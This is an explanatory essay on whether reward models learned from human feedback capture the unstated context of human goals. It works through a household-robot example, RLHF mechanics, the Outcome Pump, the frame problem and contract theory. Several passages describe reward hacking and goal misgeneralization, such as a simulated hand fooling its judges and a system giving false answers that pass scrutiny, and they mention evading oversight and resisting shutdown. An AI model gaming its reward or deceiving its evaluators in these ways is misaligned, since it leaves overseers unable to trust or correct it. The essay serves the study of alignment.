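# Can a learned objective function capture the context behind a human goal?

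## What is a learned objective, and what is the context behind a goal?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries actions, receives a number for each, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers. The rule that assigns the numbers is the *objective function*, which researchers mostly call the reward function. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes it as giving an agent (the acting system) the value of every combination of state and action.

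*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the simple example of a thermostat that earns 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random. After much trial and error, it learns to heat the room when it is cold and stop when it is warm. This works because the points almost match what the owner wants, but even here the owner has left something out, such as a preference not to heat an empty house.

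For most tasks, nobody knows how to write such a rule, so researchers also train machines to learn it from people. An objective function learned from human data is called a *reward model*. But what people say or click expresses only part of what they want. They take the rest for granted, and how much of it a reward model captures is an open question.

### The kitchen table

Suppose a household robot is told to "clear the kitchen table", which holds four dirty plates, a newspaper and a half-finished 500-piece jigsaw. The right way to follow this instruction depends on circumstances it doesn't mention. On an ordinary evening, a person would take the plates, perhaps fold the newspaper, and leave the jigsaw alone. If guests were arriving for dinner in twenty minutes, they would also move the jigsaw, keeping it in one piece on a board and putting it somewhere nobody will sit. If the stove beside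 the table were still hot, they wouldn't put the newspaper there, even though the stove is the handiest surface.

The *context* of a goal is the set of purposes, circumstances and unstated exceptions that determine whether an outcome fulfils it. The *point* of a goal is narrower, and means the reason the person wanted it. If guests are coming to dinner, the point of clearing the table is to have somewhere to eat. The point matters because the person would use it to decide cases that nobody foresaw. For example, a request to clear the table is unlikely to mention a cat asleep on it, but anyone who knows the table is for dinner knows to move the cat.

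Goals between people also depend on unstated context. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract doesn't say so, but neither party means it to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment if the peas arrive rotten. People fill in these missing terms from culture and law without noticing. A robot can do this only if someone has built in that background or the robot has learned it.

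*Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) starts with the example of a robot tidying a desk that has a carefully built Lego sports car on it, which a person would leave intact. The researchers collected photographs of 308 objects on 70 untidy surfaces in real homes and offices, and wrote a multiple-choice question for each object in which the right action depends on the object's state. For example, a clean cup stays where it is, a full one goes on a coaster, a cracked one goes in the bin, and a cup of pens needs its pens sorted. Five people then chose the best option for each object using close-up pictures from five angles. On average, they agreed 67% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be carelessness, but Kwon and colleagues suspect that in some cases there is no single appropriate action, and that a robot would have to ask the owner. If so, part of the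 context is not in the scene, and better cameras would not capture it.

Newer systems get some of this context in writing. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for household robots, includes a "household memory" that specifies where belongings go, how the household sorts its waste, and what a person needs for a particular outing (Emma takes her wallet and power bank when she works away from home). In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a robot waits until a workstation is unoccupied before it touches the desk. It reasons in its log that an object's presence alone does not justify throwing it away, then bins an empty juice bottle. Neither example shows that an objective function has captured the context, since a robot can read a note about the jigsaw regardless of what its training rewarded.

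### Proxies

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants, but the two can differ. For the kitchen table, an obvious proxy is the number of objects removed, at one point each. This works well when the table holds only plates and a newspaper. When the jigsaw is there too, the plates are worth 4 points and the loose pieces up to 500, so the robot scores far more by removing the pieces, which destroys an evening's work, than by removing the plates.

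Systems do find such gaps. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the boat went in circles hitting targets and never finished the race. This is called reward hacking. Learning the objective from people does not remove the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as itself a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

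### Three ways to give a machine an objective

A designer can write the objective down, which takes little effort and lets anybody inspect the result, but it is hard to know what to write. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate this difficulty by asking what a suitable reward function would be for a robot that helps around the house. A designer could subtract 50 points for disturbing a jigsaw, but that penalty wouldn't cover a chess game left on the table in another household.

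*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) takes a record of what people did and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Suppose the robot watches a family clear the table for a month, during which nobody touches the jigsaw. A reward function that assigns value to unfinished jigsaws would explain the record, but so would one that penalises picking up small pieces of cardboard, and the two would make the robot behave differently on the night the guests come. Kaufmann and colleagues count this ambiguity among the inherent difficulties of the method, along with the fact that people often do not demonstrate what they would want from a machine. For example, a parent with a bad back may clear the table in six slow trips, which nobody would want the robot to copy.

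The remaining option is to show a person two attempts and ask which is better. Most people can answer even if they can't define a well-cleared table. Comparisons are also much easier to give than demonstrations, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, and the person need not be good at the task. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually relies on such comparisons, and its developers proposed it for goals that people can recognise but not specify. It grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. The name RLHF came about ten years later.

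### RLHF step by step

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the policy, which is the rule the system uses to choose what to do. These steps require a system that already does roughly the right kind of thing. After its initial training, a language model only continues text, so developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers.

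To collect feedback, researchers have the system attempt the same task several times and ask people to compare the attempts. For the robot, a person might compare two video clips. In clip *a*, the robot stacks the plates in the sink and leaves the jigsaw alone, and in clip *b*, it sweeps everything into a box. The person picks *a*. For a language model, the person compares two answers to the same prompt.

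Next comes the reward model. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing its last stage with a small component that outputs a single number. It takes in the prompt and one answer, and its output is the score of that answer. To get from scores to choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(b) − u(a)))

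Here u(a) and u(b) are the scores of the two options. Suppose clip *a* scores 1.386 more than clip *b*. Then exp(−1.386) is 0.25, and 1/(1 + 0.25) is 0.80, so the model predicts that people will choose *a* 80% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and doubling the difference to 2.772 gives about 94%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score has no meaning on its own. Scores of 101.386 and 100 give the same prediction as scores of 1.386 and 0.

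Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. If the model gives *a* a probability of 80% and the person picks *a*, the penalty is 0.22. If the person picks *b*, the penalty is 1.61, and training moves the two scores closer together. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the formula a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because it gives a simple loss, not because it captures every reason preferences vary.

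The last step uses the reward model as the objective function. The system produces new attempts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting system, so training maximises the average score minus β times that distance. A larger β keeps the system closer to the starting system but leaves it less freedom to increase the score.

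Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF, used about 10,000 examples for the first training in answering, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step. Developers often repeat the cycle with new comparisons. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Those problems don't need a human judge, but it is hard to see how a program could check that a table is clear in the sense its owner meant.

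### Where the context can get lost

A piece of context must get through several stages to affect what the robot does. Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. When studying context, it helps to split the feedback stage in two, because a judge who doesn't know a fact needs a different remedy from one who knows it but has no way to pass it on.

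The person judging may lack the context. A judge who watches a clip of the robot putting a newspaper on the stove cannot see that the stove is hot, and may well prefer that clip because the table looks tidier. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object instead of grasping it, because the judges could not see the difference.

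Even a judge who knows the context may not be able to convey it through the signal. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. Someone might pick the clip with the intact jigsaw because they care about the jigsaw, or because the robot dropped a cup in the other clip, and the recorded choice would be the same. Choices also reflect more than the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that preference labels are not ground truth, because people make these judgements under particular instructions, in a particular culture, and with limited time. Many comparisons together can convey context that a single comparison leaves out, provided the clips differ in the relevant ways.

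The reward model may not receive the context or may not learn it. If the judge knew about the guests but the model's input is only the video, no amount of training on that input will teach it which evenings had guests. If the input includes the calendar but no comparison ever involved a dinner party, the model has had no reason to use that information. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that reward functions from RLHF reflect human values only within the scenarios that designers or annotators provided. One of its examples is the rule "no harmful bias", because both "harmful" and "bias" change meaning with the setting.

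Even when a reward model has captured some of the context, it can still fail under optimisation, which moves the system towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour that nobody compared. For example, a reward model might learn to score intact jigsaws highly from clips in which the robot left them on the table. It may then give an equally good score to a robot that glues the pieces down, because no judge saw a clip of that and rated it worse.

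A system can competently pursue an undesired goal in a new situation even when its objective was specified correctly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can happen when pursuing the undesired goal worked equally well in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

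### Representing the point and rewarding it

Discussions of this subject often confuse two questions. One is whether a machine can *represent* the point of a goal, meaning that something in it distinguishes outcomes that serve that point from those that do not, well enough to, for example, answer questions about them. The other is whether its training objective *rewards* serving that point.

A robot can know the context behind a goal even if its learned objective doesn't reward it for using that knowledge. If asked whether to take apart a half-finished jigsaw, a robot that runs on a language model may well reply that somebody is working on it. But its objective won't reward it for acting on that knowledge if it was trained on before-and-after photographs of tables, and the judges didn't know whose jigsaw it was and always preferred the emptier table. The opposite case is just as possible.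 Even if the judges always preferred to leave the jigsaw alone, the robot could still put it in the box because its camera is too coarse to tell a jigsaw from a patterned placemat.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), makes a similar distinction for harm. It defines misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, and a mistake as a system causing harm without knowing that its outputs would do so. It uses "know" very broadly, so even an instinctive bias counts. For example, a system that overloads a power line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance has made a mistake, while one that gives confident answers it knows are false, but which stand up to human scrutiny, is misaligned.

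The plan therefore proposes different remedies for mistakes and misalignment. For mistakes, it lists more capable AI among the main mitigations, along with ordinary safety engineering such as staged deployment. For misalignment, it starts with better oversight, which means improving what people can judge and reward. A more capable robot would probably recognise the jigsaw, the hot stove and the signs of a dinner party. But if its reward still came from photographs of empty tables, that recognition could just as easily help it empty the table faster.

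## Why can the context not simply be written into the goal?

If a robot takes apart a jigsaw because nobody told it not to, its owner could add a rule about jigsaws, another about hot stoves, and another for evenings when guests are coming. If such a list could cover everything that matters, nobody would need a machine to learn it. People have argued that no list can, based on a thought experiment about wishes, on logic, on the economics of contracts and on the mathematics of reward functions. These arguments do not all prove the same thing, and some apply much less to learned objectives than to written ones.

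### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made a well-known version of the case in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that has no mind and understands no English. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the user specifies heads and then flips a coin, the user sees heads.

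The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If a fair coin toss has a 99% chance of a reset after heads and a 1% chance after tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads. To maximise something, the user makes a reset less likely the more of it there is. These settings do the same job as an objective function.

Now suppose the user's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and the user is in a wheelchair and can't go in. The user identifies her by holding a photograph up to the pump's scanner, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. She is now far from the centre, so a reset is very unlikely.

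Suppose the user had ruled out explosions by making a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials scatter too widely. Then the mother falls from an upstairs window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky drafts a longer wish that also rules out the walls crumbling until the building has no boundary, and the fire burning out before a rescue worker carries out her body, but it is easy to think of other bad outcomes.

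Each clause leaves another gap because people write down what they reject but not why. Nobody has a stored rule against blowing up a building with their mother in it. They imagine the explosion, see that she would die, and reject it for that reason, but the clause they write forbids only the explosion. To cover everything this way, they would have to record their verdict on every possible course of events, which Yudkowsky compares to programming arithmetic by entering one sum at a time. People also underestimate how many clauses they need, because the worst plans never occur to them. For example, "Get my mother out" sounds safe because no human rescuer would consider explosives.

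The user could instead wish for her to be kept alive. But that wish would be met if she survived with terrible burns, or landed unhurt on a desert island, far from everyone she knows. The user would accept the family dog dying while fetching help, though they would rather it lived, and they would not trade another person's life for hers. Each of these judgements depends on something else the user values. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A finite description of that morality would cover every judgement a person would make, but it would not be short.

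As a catch-all, the pump has an Emergency Regret Button and is set to make any future in which the user presses it extremely unlikely. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button. Pressing it was only a proxy for regret. This is directly relevant to learned objectives, which also depend on a person's reactions.

The strength of the argument depends on how powerful the system is. The pump can bring about almost anything physics allows, while a household robot with two arms and a slow walking pace has far fewer ways to surprise its owner, so a short list of rules covers much more of what it might do. Yudkowsky allows for this by putting genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent" in a separate category. His argument is therefore a reason to trust a list less as the system gets better at finding unusual ways to score highly.

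Yudkowsky's argument is about how much an objective must contain. It leaves open whether a machine could *learn* a description that is too long for anyone to write. In a note he added in 2024, he denies ever having argued that a machine could not understand human values.

### The frame problem

Perhaps one general clause could replace thousands of particular ones, such as "and leave everything else as it is". Researchers who tried to make machines reason in formal logic ran into a related difficulty in 1969, and called it the frame problem. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it with two rules:

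- After you paint an object a colour, it has that colour.
- After you move an object to a place, it is in that place.

Suppose an object is red and in the house, and somebody paints it blue and moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that it is blue and in the garden. Classical logic proves only that it is in the garden, because the rules leave open whether moving an object changes its colour. The designer has to add that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. Logicians call these additions frame axioms.

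Most actions leave most things unchanged, so with M actions and N properties the designer needs nearly M × N frame axioms. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000, all of them too obvious for a person to mention.

The designer would like to write a single default rule, that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic does not allow such a rule, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion, and a default has to be withdrawn when an exception turns up, as when somebody moves the object into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed logics that allow defaults. This took many years, but the encyclopedia now describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved". So one general clause can sometimes replace an enormous list, and an open-ended set of exceptions does not by itself make a formal system unworkable.

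However, this default doesn't cover what matters to anyone. The robot can use it to conclude that the jigsaw will stay where it is when the plates are removed, but not to work out whether the owner would mind if the jigsaw were removed too.

Philosophers saw the frame problem as part of the wider puzzle of how anyone works out what is relevant. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and has to update its beliefs. The cup has moved but the teapot hasn't, and any spoon in the cup has moved too. Many programs update only the beliefs that the action directly concerns, so they would miss the spoon. But a robot with as many beliefs as a person could hardly recheck them all every time it moved its arm.

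To check only the relevant facts, the robot has to know which ones are relevant, and that depends on what it is doing. If it is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. A designer could list which facts matter in which context, but the robot would then have to recognise which context it was in. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, argued that recognising a context requires picking out relevant features, and that some broader context makes those features relevant. The designer then faces what he called "a regress of contexts".

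Four extra chairs at the kitchen table suggest that guests are coming, so it matters that the jigsaw is in the way. But the chairs might be there because somebody has just mopped the next room. A rule about wet floors would help with that case, though not when the floor is wet and guests are also coming.

Dreyfus thought that people cope with familiar situations by skill, not by consulting a list. This skill relies on a background of practices that nobody could write down as a set of facts (closely related to what other writers call tacit knowledge). The philosopher Michael Wheeler sees the same regress, and thinks researchers can escape it only if they stop treating the mind as something that reasons over stored descriptions. He points to Rodney Brooks's work on robots that respond directly to their surroundings. Dreyfus agreed only in part, saying that the early robots of this kind "finesse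 rather than solve the frame problem".

One good reply to Dreyfus is that people also miss things, so a robot may need only a rough cut-off that works most of the time. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this doesn't explain where to put the cut-off, which was the original question. Another good reply is that the regress may end at some level, where a fixed set of rules is enough. Critics answer that rule-based AI had its successes in narrow settings such as chess, where the designers knew in advance which facts could matter. Fast computing doesn't solve the problem either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to realise that bananas and mandolins are what matter.

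The argument is aimed at machines that store their knowledge as sentences, so it is a serious objection to writing the context into the goal but a weaker one to learning it. A reward model built from a neural network has no list of relevant facts that someone must complete. According to the encyclopedia, though, some philosophers think the problem arises for such networks too. Researchers can test whether a particular network picks out the right features, and the regress doesn't settle the answer in advance.

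In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Cannon makes the much stronger claim that aligning a machine with human values and solving the frame problem are the same task. He describes the worry about a machine that "solves" climate change by getting rid of people as a worry about relevance, because the machine has solved the problem but not in the relevant way. He thinks researchers have concentrated on stating the objective correctly, when they should be asking how to make the same things relevant to a machine as to a person.

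Cannon's proposal comes from enactivism, a school of cognitive science that treats thinking as something a creature does with its body in its surroundings. He argues that the more a machine resembles people in these respects, the more its sense of what is relevant will match theirs. He also sees a trade-off, since people want AI partly because it is different from them.

The two problems overlap, but they are not the same. A robot might work out every relevant consequence of emptying the table and still empty it, because its objective doesn't reward it for acting on what it knows. A robot whose objective is exactly what its owner would want can still lose the spoon if it fails to work out the consequences of its actions.

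### Incomplete contracts

People often give each other incomplete instructions, and it usually works. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask why, and what a machine would need to handle such instructions too. In economics, a complete contract specifies what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. A perfect reward function would do the same, and the reasons nobody writes complete contracts apply fairly well to reward functions too.

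Some gaps in a contract arise because nobody can think of everything, or because doing so would take more effort than it is worth. Others arise because a court could not check whether a condition held. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare these conditions to ones that no known technique can get a machine to learn. People also leave some gaps on purpose. They may plan to renegotiate once they know more, or they may prefer to let a judge with better information decide. Similarly, a designer can release a system with a rough reward and revise the reward later, though the system may do harm in the meantime.

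Adding a clause can even make a contract worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. Scores are easier to measure than creative problem-solving, so teachers shift their effort to test preparation, and the school might do better to pay a fixed salary. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend unnecessary ones. Likewise, the designer of a self-driving car may do better to reward speed less strongly than they could, because they have no equally reliable way to reward consideration for other drivers. This objection differs from Yudkowsky's argument that the list never ends, because the problem here is that rewarding one thing people want, even when it is measured accurately, draws effort away from another.

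Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield show how people manage with gaps by comparing a robot with a human mover. The robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase is later placed in its path, it knocks the vase over because its reward covers only boxes. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. In law, her contract includes *implied terms* as well as written ones. If she breaks the vase, the owner may charge her for it, she may lose work as word gets around, and she will probably feel bad. Courts supply implied terms when there is a dispute, but people mostly apply them without one because they can predict what others would say. These terms also protect the mover. For example, she doesn't have to finish the job if the owner locks her out.

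Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list cases where giving the robot one such term, like "change as little as possible", would be wrong. The boxes may hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the same patients may believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think building a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract.

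Instead, they want a machine that can do what the mover does. It would have to predict whether the people around it would judge an action wrong in the circumstances, and count that predicted judgement against the action. Children show the beginnings of the first ability between the ages of two and three, when they understand that a rule can apply in one setting and not in another.

This is a convincing account of how people manage, but norms supply only the part of the context that a community shares. Neighbours or a judge could tell the robot that it is wrong to break other people's things, but not that this family needs the table at eight o'clock. The machine also has to learn to predict what others would condemn, and its predictions can be wrong in the same ways as a reward model. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer their proposal as a conjecture and a programme of research, so there is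 no working system to judge it by.

In 2025, Stańczak and colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, restated the argument for language models. In their contract, the model acts and receives a reward that depends on the prompt and the response. Nobody can specify the right reward for every response to every prompt, so the contract has gaps. For example, a model asked for ideas for the evening might suggest a bar to somebody who lives where alcohol is illegal. The missing terms also change over time. A model trained mostly on text from before the Covid-19 pandemic might treat working from home as unprofessional.

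Stańczak and colleagues look for implied terms in collections of social norms, in economic methods for balancing the interests of different groups, and in written principles that a model uses to criticise its own drafts. Their position paper deliberately leaves out technical details, and they acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied whether collections of norms improve a model's behaviour. They also warn against taking the comparison with contracts too literally, because a contract has a few known parties, while a language model affects many people whose norms conflict. They therefore want the people affected to help decide what fills the gaps in the contract, which they don't expect anyone to complete.

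### Tasks that a reward function cannot express

Even someone who knew exactly what they wanted in every situation might be unable to write it as a reward function of the usual kind. Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov* reward function, which scores the current state and action regardless of what happened earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any such function.

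One of their examples is a robot on a grid whose state is only its position. Its task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever of the four it is. Four policies are therefore acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward function makes these four strictly better than every other policy.

The reason is easiest to see when the robot might start in any square. For "always right" and "always up" to both be best policies, moving right and moving up must both be best moves in every square. But then a robot that alternates between right and up also makes a best move every time, so it scores as well as one that keeps straight on. To distinguish the two, the reward function would have to depend on which way the robot was already going, and the robot's position doesn't include that information.

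The example they prove in detail has two states and two actions, and the robot must choose each action in exactly one state. A household version would be a robot that wipes the kitchen and then the bathroom, and must use a different cloth in each. Either cloth may go in either room. Say the designer gives points for each combination of room and cloth:

| What the robot does | Acceptable? | Total score |
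|---|---|---|
| Red in kitchen, blue in bathroom | Yes | K(red) + B(blue) |
| Blue in kitchen, red in bathroom | Yes | K(blue) + B(red) |
| Red in both | No | K(red) + B(red) |
| Blue in both | No | K(blue) + B(blue) |

The two acceptable rows add up to K(red) + K(blue) + B(red) + B(blue), and so do the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, whatever numbers we choose, at least one unacceptable plan scores at least as high as one of the acceptable plans. For example, if each acceptable plan earns 10 points, the unacceptable plans total 20 points, so at least one of them earns 10 or more.

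Such tasks also arise outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues generated small random environments, most of them with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. In nearly every setting, no reward function could capture some of these sets. The share that a reward function could capture fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also provide an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists and reports when there is none.

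Another of their theorems is more directly relevant to context. A task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single reward function that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues conclude that the designer needs to know exactly which environment the machine will be in. In the kitchen table example, one set of points might suit the Smiths' house and another the Joneses', while no single set suits both.

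The designer could instead specify the behaviour directly. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward of +1 for following a particular policy and −1 for anything else will always express that policy, provided it needs no memory. But the designer must then know the right action in every state, which again requires the endless table of verdicts that Yudkowsky described.

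A better solution is to let the reward depend on the past. If the robot's state records which cloth it used in the kitchen, the designer can give a point for using the other one in the bathroom. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out how widely this approach applies. The reward hypothesis is the claim by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward.

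Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything the machine observes and does. If these preferences satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice, some reward function always fits them, as long as it can depend on the whole history. Whatever computes the reward must then store that history.

A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, under which putting the same step before two continuations may weaken or cancel a person's preference between them, but may not reverse it. The cloths break this rule, because the owner prefers blue in the bathroom after red in the kitchen, and red after blue. Much of what people take for granted works in the same way. The owner normally prefers the jigsaw to stay on the table, but a phone call from the guests an hour ago reverses that preference.

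Remembering the past does not help with every goal. The first of the four standard axioms, completeness, requires that, given any two outcomes, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function therefore cannot encode goals that include incomparable options, or values with no common measure. Somebody may be unable to say whether it is worse to embarrass a guest or to break up a jigsaw their daughter has spent a week on. This is different from finding the two equally bad, but a reward function must still give each outcome a number.

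This argument has the firmest proof of the four, but it may be the easiest to work around in practice. The reward models that developers use for language models take the whole prompt and answer as input, so their scores can depend on anything earlier in the text, but not on what happened outside it.

### What non-experts write

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested the assumption that ordinary people have little chance of writing a reward function and would do better to state a goal. The main study had 30 participants, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Fifteen wrote objectives, and the other fifteen predicted what a machine would do if given one.

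The participants worked on three small tasks: a robot delivering a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that picks up a passenger and has to keep its battery charged. Each task involved six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions. The participants watched a video of the behaviour that their goal or reward function was supposed to produce. To state a goal, they chose the facts that should be true at the end. To write a reward function, they filled in a grid with points for taking each action while each fact was true. The researchers checked the goals against a correct list and computed what a machine would do to maximise the rewards.

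About 18% of the goals were correct, compared with about 47% of the reward functions. With 15 people and three tasks, that is 8 of 45 goals and 21 of 45 reward functions. Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier to get right. The most common mistake in the goals was to include a condition that was true only partway through the task. For example, people would add that the robot is holding the suitcase, although it puts the suitcase down in the video. This made the goal impossible to achieve. Giving points for an intermediate step does less harm in a reward function.

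The researchers then changed the videos to highlight when a fact stopped being true and tried again with five people, who got 73% of the goals and 67% of the reward functions correct. In another version, 15 people did a navigation task in which they gave points only for facts, not for actions, and 67% of both the goals and the reward functions were correct. Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts are about equally good at both. The group that predicted behaviour was also about equally accurate with goals (93%) and rewards (91%). But the participants who wrote them took about 1.8 times as long over rewards, found them more demanding, and mostly said that goals were easier.

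These results are evidence against the idea that ordinary people write wrong objectives because they struggle with numbers. Participants more often included too much than too little, contrary to what the researchers and others had expected. More than half of the objectives in the main study were still wrong, even though the tasks had only a handful of facts and involved no chance.

The tasks were also easy because the participants had already seen the right behaviour and every relevant fact was on the screen. They had to translate that behaviour into an objective, but they never had to foresee a situation, which the user of the Outcome Pump fails to do. The owner of a household robot would have to think of the jigsaw and the guests before deciding how many points to give them. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say that they may not hold in larger or less predictable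 settings.

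## What does learning from human feedback claim to achieve?

In Rani and colleagues' study, participants often failed to write down an objective even after watching the right behaviour. Learning from human feedback removes the need to write one. Its developers assume that people can recognise a good result even when they can't specify one, so a machine could learn the goal from people's reactions to its attempts.

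Researchers have used this premise to support claims of very different strength. The most modest is that people's comparisons can teach a machine a particular behaviour without anyone writing a rule for it. A much bolder claim is that a learned reward function could capture a person's intentions well enough to remove a class of safety problems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues propose instead a machine that treats the goal as uncertain and keeps learning about it while it helps.

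### The backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. One of their examples of a hard-to-specify goal was cleaning a table.

The best-known result in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is a simulated robot called Hopper that learned to do backflips. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called a tie, or said they couldn't tell. A reward model learned to predict these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Meanwhile, the robot trained on the reward model's scores, and its new attempts supplied new clips to compare. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip,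 land upright and repeat.

With four possible responses to each question, 900 answers carry at most 225 bytes of information, about as much as two or three sentences of plain text. This is very efficient, but it also suggests that the judges had little to convey. A backflip in an empty simulation has almost no context, since there is nobody to hurt and nothing to break. The researchers themselves were the judges, and their evidence for the backflip was a video rather than a measured score.

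The backflip could also be specified by hand. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used a hand-written reward for backflips, which it credits to Christiano and colleagues. The reward increases with the number of backflips the robot completes in a given time. The experiment therefore shows that people can teach a goal without writing it down, but it doesn't show that they couldn't have written it down.

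Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on tasks with a known score, which they hid from the system. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real score. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The system never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

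The contractors judged these tasks partly by following the researchers' instructions. For example, the researchers told them to prefer a simulated "ant" that was standing upright, and this helped it learn faster. They also told the contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how a player had got into its situation. This is reasonable for a game in which points add up from moment to moment. But a judge who followed the same rule for the kitchen table would have to ignore the guests' phone call saying they were coming.

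The timing of the feedback mattered too. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes learned how to avoid losing points in Pong but not how to win them, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the system's behaviour changes.

### Reward modelling as a general solution

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the method into a research programme for making AI systems behave as their users intend. They wanted to separate learning *what* to achieve from learning *how* to achieve it, using a reward model for the first and reinforcement learning for the second.

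They explain why intentions matter using a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. No human would have recommended its 37th move in one game, yet the move turned the game in its favour. Other systems have scored well by exploiting a bug in a simulator. A rule against surprising ways to get a high score would rule out both the brilliant move and the cheating. Telling them apart requires information about the goal's purpose.

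The first of Leike and colleagues' two assumptions is that a machine can learn a user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". They find this plausible because most people can work out what others want, and because machine learning already works for concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a person can label a cat from a photograph alone but can't tell from a photograph of a jigsaw whether anyone still wants to finish it.

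Leike and colleagues' second assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. A person can see that a robot has dropped a plate even if they couldn't program its arm. Leike and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer may be as hard as finding it. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check.

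If both assumptions hold, Leike and colleagues hope to solve *all* the problems that arise when a system's incentives differ from what its user intended. These include damaging side effects, cheating when nobody is watching, and resisting being switched off. To show that a suitable reward function exists, they imagine one that gives reward only for histories in which the system behaves well.

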